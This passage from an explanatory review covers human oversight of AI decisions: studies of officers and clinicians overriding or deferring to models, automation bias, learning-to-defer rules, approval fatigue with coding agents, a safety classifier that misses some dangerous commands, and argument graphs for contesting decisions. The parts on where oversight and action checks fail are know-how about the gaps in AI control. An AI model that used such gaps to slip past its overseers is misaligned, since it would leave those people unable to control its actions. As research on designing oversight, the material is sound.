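Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2022 admissions round at a selective American university. They trained two models of similar accuracy on past decisions to predict admission, and each model rated applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. An officer who followed the scores would therefore admit more applicants when shown the more favourable one.

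Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The influence could still be moderate, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs up to about 1.1 points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would increase their chance of admission by roughly a quarter. Officers also had material that the models lacked, such as recommendation letters, and the score came with no proposed decision to override. The experiment shows that officers were largely independent of the score, but it cannot show that they judged well, because admissions have no agreed right answer.

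Cardiologists in a study by Mahdavi (2026) often rejected an AI system's readings of heart scans, at rates that varied widely. They gave a similar reason for their independence, mainly that the system could not take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. That would be a good reason to override the system if the history really changes the diagnosis. But the weaker judges in the Angelova study also had extra information, and it made their decisions worse.

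### Automation bias in the laboratory

Field studies mostly find that people depart from recommendations too freely. Laboratory studies often find the opposite tendency, automation bias, in which people accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and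 45.5 per cent.

A person who misses some errors can still be useful if she catches the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova had people monitor an algorithm's recommendations. Lee and colleagues report that these monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Large errors should be the easiest to notice and the most valuable to correct, so this finding undermines the usual argument for keeping a person as a last check.

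*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of what happens when a good system breaks down. Thirty practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also did not match the sound, which gave participants another clue that something had gone wrong.

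Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen, commit to an answer and rate their confidence before they saw it, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call this kind of requirement cognitive forcing. It was meant to help people notice when the AI was wrong by having them form their own view first.

Joint accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, so the participants' overrides lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and every override was correct, so the 58 per cent accuracy was also the override rate. The participants accepted the AI's wrong answers the other 42 per cent of the time.

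In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent, while those who formed their own view first scored only 52 per cent. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they were abandoning correct answers for wrong ones. Yet their confidence in those answers fell, and sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed any.

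The breakdown in this trial was extreme. A real fault might be subtler and last for weeks, which could make it harder to spot. The participants also had no patient to examine and no medical history to read, whereas a doctor on a ward could use such evidence to check the AI's answer. Finally, the researchers cannot separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

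That other evidence may explain part of the contrast with the courts. The radiologists and the heart-sound participants judged the same image or recording as the AI, and had good reason to think it was better at the task. Judges and hotline staff often know things that the model does not, and may have aims that its score leaves out. The warehouse worker's caseworker is like the laboratory participants if he sees only last year's tax record, but more like the hotline staff if he has her wage slips.

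The quality of the system also affects how carefully people check its recommendations. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality. Those with a low-quality system learned to work with it better and improved their performance, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may sometimes do better together when the system is less accurate, because people stay alert. A city would find it hard to defend deliberately buying a worse model, but the result suggests caseworkers will need more help to stay attentive as the model improves.

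### Human oversight as a safeguard

Governments and regulators often treat a human check as a reason to allow a risky system. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people mostly cannot do the job such policies give them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed tools because an agency can answer any complaint about the model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official also takes blame that belongs to the agency or the vendor.

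The laboratory studies support the first part of this argument. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently held doctors more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the hospitals that adopt it or the regulators. Doctors are therefore held responsible for malfunctions that, the heart-sound trial suggests, they may well not detect.

Green's first claim is too sweeping if it means that overrides never work. Hotline staff resisted erroneous scores, a minority of judges improved on a good algorithm, and the judge in Dane County avoided many of the unnecessary bail orders that following the tool would have produced. These successes do less to weaken the claim about legitimacy. The judges who improved on the algorithm had the same authority as the others, saw the same reports and overrode at similar rates. It took years of records and a lot of statistical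 analysis to show that most judges were making things worse. An agency that has only assigned an official to review a tool's recommendations does not know whether that review improves decisions.

Green would require agencies to show that their proposed human oversight works before they adopt a tool. The housing office could test this on old applications for which it has established the right answer. It would mix wrong recommendations with correct ones, record which ones caseworkers override, and compare the precision of their overrides with the threshold that follows from the harm of each mistake. Part of the test should use a model that gradually gets worse, since a caseworker who copes well with a model that is right 90 per cent of the time may not notice when its accuracy drops to 60 per cent. Schlicker and colleagues would give part of the job of noticing such a decline to the organisations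 that build and run the system, because they can monitor its results across thousands of cases, while a doctor or a caseworker sees one at a time.

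## When the system stops and asks a person

A caseworker who checks every recommendation spends most of his time on files that the model got right. The office could instead let the model decide the clear applications and give him only the rest. Researchers call handing a case to a person "deferral". The caseworker cannot override a decision he never sees, so it matters a lot how the system chooses which files to hand over.

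### The confidence threshold

Many models give a probability for each possible answer. For one application, the output might be 0.70 for "refuse" and 0.30 for "grant". The simplest policy is to defer to a person whenever the higher probability falls below a threshold. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in papers on character recognition published in 1957 and 1970.

Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a hand-over cost a fixed amount *c*. If the model's highest probability is *q*, and its probabilities are accurate, deciding the file costs 1 − *q* on average. Under Chow's rule, the model decides only when this is less than *c*:

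1 − *q* < *c*, which is the same as *q* > 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Files at 0.88 and 0.96 stay with the model. A higher threshold sends more files to caseworkers, and the model normally makes fewer mistakes on the rest.

A model may do badly on a file because the evidence is ambiguous or because the file is unlike anything in its training data, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats these as separate grounds for deferral. Neither applies to the warehouse worker whose employer halved her hours, because her old income looks normal on a tax record. The model could refuse her application with 97 per cent confidence, and it might well be right about 97 per cent of the files that look like hers. Her application would reach a caseworker only if the office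 added a separate rule, such as deferring every file with an income figure more than six months old.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every hand-over, however good the person is at that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the unpigmented form. Passing those patients to a doctor helps only if the doctor does better on that form. If the doctor does worse, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence.

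Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the mistakes of the whole system, counting the model's error when it decides a case itself and the person's error when it passes the case on. They proved that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person does equally well on every decision.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the ideal rule and noted that it can include a cost for the person's time. Let *e* be the caseworker's chance of being right on this particular file, and *k* the cost of asking him, on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. The system should defer when

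*e* − *k* ≥ *q*.

Suppose the caseworker is right on 80 per cent of such files and the system ignores the time he spends on them. A file on which the model's output is 0.70 goes to him, because he is more likely to be right. A file at 0.95 stays with the model. If the system subtracts 0.05 from his accuracy to account for his time, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75, and the model keeps a file at 0.78 even though he would be slightly more likely to get it right.

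This rule could help the office whose caseworkers and model together did worse than the model alone. Suppose the model is right on 95 per cent of 600 easy files and 70 per cent of 400 hard ones, or 850 out of 1,000. If the caseworkers are right on 80 per cent of both kinds and take only the hard ones, the office gets 570 + 320 = 890 right. That is more than either the model or the caseworkers would get right alone, and the caseworkers review 400 files instead of 1,000.

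To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as a third answer, next to "grant" and "refuse". The training data are old files that show both the right answer and the person's decision. Learning to answer and to defer together lets the model specialise. In their illustration, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model is too simple to handle both. If the model is trained separately, it is fitted to everyone and does badly on both groups, but if its training takes the expert into account, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

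### Results from breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that handing selected cases to people can work. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a triage workflow, an AI system sorts the scans first, so radiologists spend less time on the low-risk ones. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that programmes using AI in various ways detected about as many cancers as conventional double reading. The triage workflows cut radiologists' initial reads by 44 to 70 per cent and the number of women called back for further tests by an average of 11 per cent.

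These savings depend heavily on the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, another review, gives no average for the workload savings because the people running each programme determine them by choosing the threshold. It reports that recalls fell by 20 per cent in a Danish programme and rose by 13 per cent in a Spanish one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two triage workflows. One would have saved 44 per cent of the reading work but missed a cancer that routine screening had found, while the other would have saved 37 per cent and missed none.

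### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that the model is right on about 70 per cent of the files it scores at 0.70. Suppose it scores a group of files at 0.95 but gets only 70 per cent of them right. The system keeps these files, and the office gets ten fewer correct decisions per hundred than if the caseworker had decided them.

Language models often report confidence that doesn't reliably show when they are wrong. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model recommended which medicines older patients could stop taking. Letting it defer uncertain cases improved accuracy only marginally, because its stated confidence never fell below 54 per cent, even when it was wrong. A simple correction to a model's confidence in one kind of case may not work in another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When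 They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked four language models to rate their confidence in their own product recommendations, and all four were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested deferral on synthetic office tasks, including the release of payments. The study fixed its target error rate in advance and recalibrated the model's confidence, but the model still made too many errors on the cases it did not pass to a person. It made some of its errors on security cases with high confidence.

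Accuracy on the cases a system keeps can also hide the mistakes that matter most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified images of the inside of the digestive tract that had a different resolution from its training images. Its accuracy rose from 68 to 85 per cent when it kept only the quarter of cases with the highest confidence. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, and the model still missed about 39 per cent of the abnormal images it kept.

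### Limited staff time

Deferring a file to a person helps only if someone has time to read it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states this condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases that need review, *L* is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the time the reviewers have. If the housing model defers 200 files a day and each takes 15 minutes, the office needs 50 hours of review a day. Six caseworkers with six free hours each can supply only 36, so they must leave 28 per cent of the files unread or hurry through all of them.

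Planning human review around the average day leaves too little capacity for busier periods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated the review of suspicious transactions. In one dataset, reviewers had to check 46 per cent of transactions on average, but that share rose above 50 per cent in about 41 per cent of the periods tested.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the cost of deferral vary with the current state of the system. In the housing example, a long queue might raise *k* from 0.05 to 0.15. The threshold would then fall to 0.65, and the model would keep the file at 0.70, which it would have handed over on a quiet day. This uses staff time efficiently, but it makes human review depend partly on the day an application arrives, which a public office might find hard to justify.

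Caseworkers also differ from one another, so when there are several, the system has to estimate each one's chance of being right on each file, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does, and then compare the best caseworker with the model. Followed strictly, this could send every hard file to the same excellent caseworker, who would soon be exhausted. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) guards against that by tracking how much work each person has already done and setting upper and lower limits on their workload. Bias matters as well as accuracy. Madras and colleagues pointed out that if the person is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often.

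### How people treat a deferred case

Most evaluations of deferral combine a person's past decisions with a model's and calculate what the two would have achieved together. This assumes that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause the condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment.

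Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, half the clinicians saw a prediction for every cause. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the correct ones. The table shows how they did on the causes for which the AI was wrong or deferred.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
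| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% |

Deferral recovered some of the accuracy lost to wrong predictions, and it returned unnecessary treatments to their usual level. But the clinicians still missed far more treatments than they did without AI. Every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to the other causes. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the rest, though the study was too small to establish that difference.

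In an earlier experiment, however, people judging wildlife conservation data became more accurate when the system told them it had deferred but hid its prediction (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2021). Jabbour and colleagues point out that those participants saw either the whole prediction or nothing, while the clinicians had to reason from a partial set.

The mix of deferred cases can also change how people decide. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that three deferral methods handed over rare kinds of case far more often than common ones. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all chest X-rays, they deferred 38 to 48 per cent of those with the rare condition. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People who saw equal numbers of both classified 72 per cent of the smooth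 galaxies correctly, compared with 62 per cent when nine in ten galaxies were smooth.

Participants did worse on the common kind of case, though one might expect them to overlook the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues think that a long run of identical answers made participants suspicious, so they wrongly switched to the other answer. The same could happen in the housing office if nearly every deferred file deserves a "grant". The researchers suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, but did not test this.

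Given these findings, *e* in the rule has to be the caseworker's accuracy on files he knows the model has deferred. If he is right 80 per cent of the time on his own but only 68 per cent after a hand-over, the file at 0.70 should have stayed with the model.

### Agents that ask before they act

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. It usually keeps the task but stops before certain steps to ask a person for permission. People can also control it in other ways, shown here for an agent that processes housing applications.

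| Control | When the person acts | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Plan editing | Before the work starts | The caseworker deletes "send the letter" from the list of steps |
| Approval request | Before one step | The agent asks whether it may send a refusal letter |
| Interruption | During the work | He stops the agent because it has opened the wrong file |
| Undo | After a step | He restores the old version of a record |

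*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval request describe the action in plain language, give the reason for it and show how easily someone could undo it. The person should be able to approve, reject or modify the action, and the agent should wait if nobody answers.

The designer also has to decide which steps need a person's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. By default, they need approval to submit a computing job or to change files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because those files can include the agents' own permission settings.

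### Approval fatigue

When requests come too often, people start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of its coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the requested actions are probably safe and deserve approval.

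Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command appeared on the screen, and only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and only about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

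*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70 against 43 per cent), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

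Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may show the script's name but none of its commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of trust in the agent.

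Anthropic responded by having Claude Code stop asking users about most steps. Since August 2026, new sessions on most Claude Code plans have by default used a second model, a classifier, to check each action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six, so adding their check would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent. The testers might have read more carefully if they had seen only a few requests, though the experiment did not test that. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes independently about AI tools, agreed that constant approval requests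 do not keep people safe, but stressed that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Plans, interruptions and undo

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Some of this difference must come from preference, since a user can reject a safe plan because she wants something else. But plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things agents show for approval, while most requests in current products show a single line of code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such previews were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without looking closely.

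Approving a plan does not settle how the agent carries it out, so people also need to be able to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users also have more reason to interrupt an agent that never pauses for approval. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with extra safeguards.

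The agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often asked in order to offer a choice between approaches, while users mostly interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections. The developers studied by Wu and colleagues also stepped in more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) than because it was about to run a risky command (34 per cent). A system that asks only about dangerous actions would miss many of the moments when people want to intervene.

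If people can undo an action, the system doesn't need to ask them as often. As with Horvitz's calendar assistant, the less harm a wrong action does, the less certain the system has to be before it acts without asking. If the harm of a wrong action is nine times the benefit of a right one, the system needs to be 90 per cent certain. If undo makes the harm no larger than the benefit, that threshold drops to 50 per cent or lower.

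An agent could then ask a person only before steps that nobody can reverse. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, although Anthropic's own model classified them without data on what happened afterwards. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. A housing office's agent would have to ask far more often, because it would send letters and release payments all day, and these are harder to reverse.

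## Negotiating with a model before deciding

A user who can only approve or reject an agent's next step has a veto. She can use it without giving a reason, so the agent has nothing to answer. In a negotiation, each side needs a way to respond to the other. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, makes a similar distinction in European data protection law. A person who objects to a company using her data for marketing exercises a "mere veto", and the company must stop without her having to justify the objection. To contest an automated decision, she must argue against it, and the organisation must hear and judge her argument.

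Systems differ in how much negotiation they allow. The simplest let a person adjust the model's number slightly. Others rerun the model on new facts, compare its reasons one by one with the person's, or calculate the recommendation from the arguments for and against it.

### Adjusting a forecast within limits

People often stop using an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if they make more mistakes themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether giving people a little control would change that. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

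Three of the four groups had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. In the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, 32 per cent chose the model. In the group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and in the group that could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 per cent did. The groups with some control also made smaller errors and earned more money.

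The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could make no adjustment, 47 per cent chose the model, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that misses by 17.5, and participants with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People apparently wanted some control but cared little about how much.

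In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.20 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Participants' own judgment therefore added little or nothing to the model's accuracy, and it reduced accuracy when there was no limit on their changes. Giving people control helped because it persuaded them to use the model at all.

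Dietvorst and colleagues caution that a tight limit may not help when people have important information that the model lacks. The warehouse worker's caseworker has such information, because he knows that her wage has fallen by about half. If he could change her income by at most 10 per cent, the system would still use 90 per cent of her old wage. The exchange is also one-sided, because the model calculates a figure once and does not revise it after his adjustment.

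### Adding a fact and running the model again

The caseworker can get a response from the model by correcting the file and running it again, as he did with the warehouse worker's wage slips. A rerun shows him what the recommendation depends on. If the screen had still shown "refuse" with her current income, something else in the file would have caused the refusal, and he could have looked for it. An official could misuse reruns by trying different figures until the recommendation changes. The office could guard against this by requiring a document for every new figure and keeping both outputs on file.

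This method works only if the model can take the new fact into account. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender with three rules. A person who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed people get a loan, and everyone else is refused. An applicant who took parental leave gains nothing by correcting her file, because the file is accurate. She objects that the first rule treats parental leave like any other career break.

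A rejected loan applicant could contest the output by saying she should get the loan, or the reasoning by objecting to the step from "career break" to "not continuously employed". A bank manager or regulator could contest the model as a whole and ask for a different rule for everyone. Leofante and colleagues separate these three targets and set aside complaints about wrong inputs as trivial, because correcting an input doesn't change the model. Such complaints still matter to a tenant with an outdated tax record, but a dispute about how a fact should count requires both sides to compare reasons.

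### Comparing reasons point by point

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for comparing a person's reasons with a model's, tested on graduate admissions. The participant reads an applicant's profile and uses a slider for each attribute to indicate how far it raises or lowers the chance of admission. The system then shows the model's weights. For example, the participant might indicate that the applicant's grades lower the chance by 5 percentage points, while the model's weight raises it by 13. The system points out the large disagreements, the participant discusses them with it in a chat window, and both sets of weights can change. Changing a weight also changes the overall prediction based on it. The participant makes the final decision.

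The language model GPT-3.5 handles the conversation, but the weights come from a simpler statistical model trained on synthetic profiles of applicants to an American public university. If a participant writes that a grade average of 3.16 is not bad, the system can look up where 3.16 falls among all applicants and reply with that figure. This is meant to stop the language model from inventing evidence.

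The language model also scores the participant's argument from 0 to 1, using nine criteria such as relevance, evidence and logic. Let *S* be this score and *U* the statistical model's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1. If the model's weight for an attribute is *A* and the participant's is *H*, the model's new weight is

[(1 − *U*) × *A* + *S* × *H*] / (1 − *U* + *S*).

For the grades, *A* = +13 and *H* = −5. If *U* is 0.2, an argument that scores 0.4 moves the model's weight to +7, and one that scores 0.8 moves it to +4. A score of zero changes nothing. Better arguments therefore have more influence, as they should in a negotiation. But any score above zero moves the model towards the participant, even if the evidence on the other side is stronger. If the system applied the formula again to the same 0.4 argument, the weight would fall from +7 to +3, although the participant had said nothing new.

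The experiment had 153 participants who had been admitted to an American graduate programme. Each judged four applicants from the same synthetic dataset. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, saw the model's recommendation and weights, and could then change their minds. The third group deliberated with the system. Ma and colleagues chose cases that were hard for both people and the model, which was right on 80 per cent of its test data but on only about half of these cases.

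| | Recommendation with explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Wrong decision when the model was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong decision when the model was right | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who deliberated with the model made more correct decisions than people who received its recommendation with an explanation, and they were less likely to share its mistakes. They were not clearly more likely to reject its correct answers, since the difference in the fourth row could be due to chance. People who worked alone scored in between, and the deliberation group's lead over them could also be due to chance.

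The model did no better than chance on these cases, so anyone who paid less attention to it would have avoided some mistakes. Participants who deliberated typically moved only about 9 per cent of the way from their first estimate towards the model's, compared with 54 per cent in the group that saw an explanation. The study is therefore better evidence that discussion protects people from bad recommendations than that it helps them use good ones. Ma and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for cases where the model does well. Some of the benefit may also have come from spending seven times as long on each decision.

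The conversations did bring up one serious flaw. The model added 11 points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and subtracted 4 for coming from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants who deliberated noticed a bias. One asked why an applicant's country mattered at all. Adjusting the weight for one applicant would not resolve that objection, which was to the whole model.

### A graph of arguments

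Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which support or attack others. In one widely used version, every argument has a *base score*, which measures how convincing it is by itself, and a *strength*, which also takes into account the arguments for and against it. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. The claim under dispute is also an argument, and the system accepts it if its strength is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

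Researchers have proposed several rules for calculating strength. One of the best known is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers, whose strength is simply their base score, and works inwards to the claim. For an argument with base score *b*, the first step is to combine the strengths of its attackers into one number:

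*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ).

The same formula combines its supporters into a number *s*. If an argument has no attackers, *a* is zero, and if it has no supporters, *s* is zero. The strength is then

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* is at least as large as *a*, and

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if *a* is larger.

If the supporters outweigh the attackers, the argument's score rises part of the way from its base score to 1, and the size of the difference determines how far. If the attackers outweigh the supporters, the score falls towards 0 in the same way.

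Suppose the claim in the housing office is "refuse this application", with a neutral base score of 0.5. It has one supporter, "the tax record shows an income above the limit", with a score of 0.6, and one attacker, "the tax record is out of date", with a score of 0.4. The supporter's score is 0.2 higher than the attacker's, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and the system recommends refusal.

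The warehouse worker now adds a second attacker, "my employer halved my hours in March, as these wage slips show", which gets a score of 0.7. The combined attack rises to 1 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.82. This exceeds the support by 0.22, so the strength of "refuse" falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39. The recommendation is reversed, and the caseworker can see which argument changed it.

She could also have used her argument to attack the supporter, since the wage slips are a reason to distrust the tax record. The supporter's strength would then fall from 0.6 to 0.18. The claim would again end up at 0.39, but with other numbers the two placements usually give different results. If the tax record had a strength of 1, no attack on the claim itself could bring "refuse" below 0.5, so she would have to attack the tax record.

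The result depends heavily on who sets the base scores. If her argument had received a base score of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the combined attack would have been 0.58 and "refuse" would have survived with a strength of 0.51. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) stresses that the framework fixes only the range of the base scores, and an assessor has to supply the values. It also warns that strengths are scores for comparing options, not calibrated probabilities, so a strength of 0.39 does not mean that the refusal has a 39 per cent chance of being right.

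Another weakness is that DF-QuAD counts a repeated argument twice. If the applicant had no wage slips and submitted the 0.4 argument again in different words, the combined attack would rise to 0.64 and "refuse" would fall to 0.48. An office using such a graph would have to merge duplicate arguments before calculating anything.

### Argument graphs written by language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write and score the arguments. For a claim such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", the model writes one argument for and one against and rates how convincing each is. DF-QuAD then uses these ratings to calculate whether to accept the claim. A deeper version adds arguments for and against each of the first two.

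They tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. One set covered common misconceptions, one required several steps of reasoning, and one came from medical exams. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for some of the models, using the simpler graph. In the "own score" column, the language model also rates the claim itself, and that rating becomes the claim's base score. In the "neutral" column, the claim starts at 0.5.

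| Claims and model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, own score | Graph, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Mixtral | 77% | 76% | 81% | 72% |
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The graphs were about as accurate as the other methods when the claim started with the model's own score, but clearly less accurate when it started with a neutral one. With the neutral score, the arguments alone determine the verdict. The more accurate version also relies on the model's confidence in the claim, which no argument in the graph explains.

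Among later systems, *ARGORA* (2026) reports that accuracy with GPT-4o mini rose from 82.4 to 88.6 per cent on questions about common misconceptions and from 63.2 to 66.4 per cent on murder mysteries. This evidence is based on a small number of changed answers. On the misconceptions questions, the best scoring rule corrected nine wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. On a set of difficult science questions, the DF-QuAD scoring rule corrected twelve and made ten right answers wrong.

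Other researchers have changed how the graph is built. *MArgE* (2025) merges arguments from several language models into one graph. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains models to write and score arguments, and allows a third verdict, "uncertain". An office could pass files with that verdict to a caseworker.

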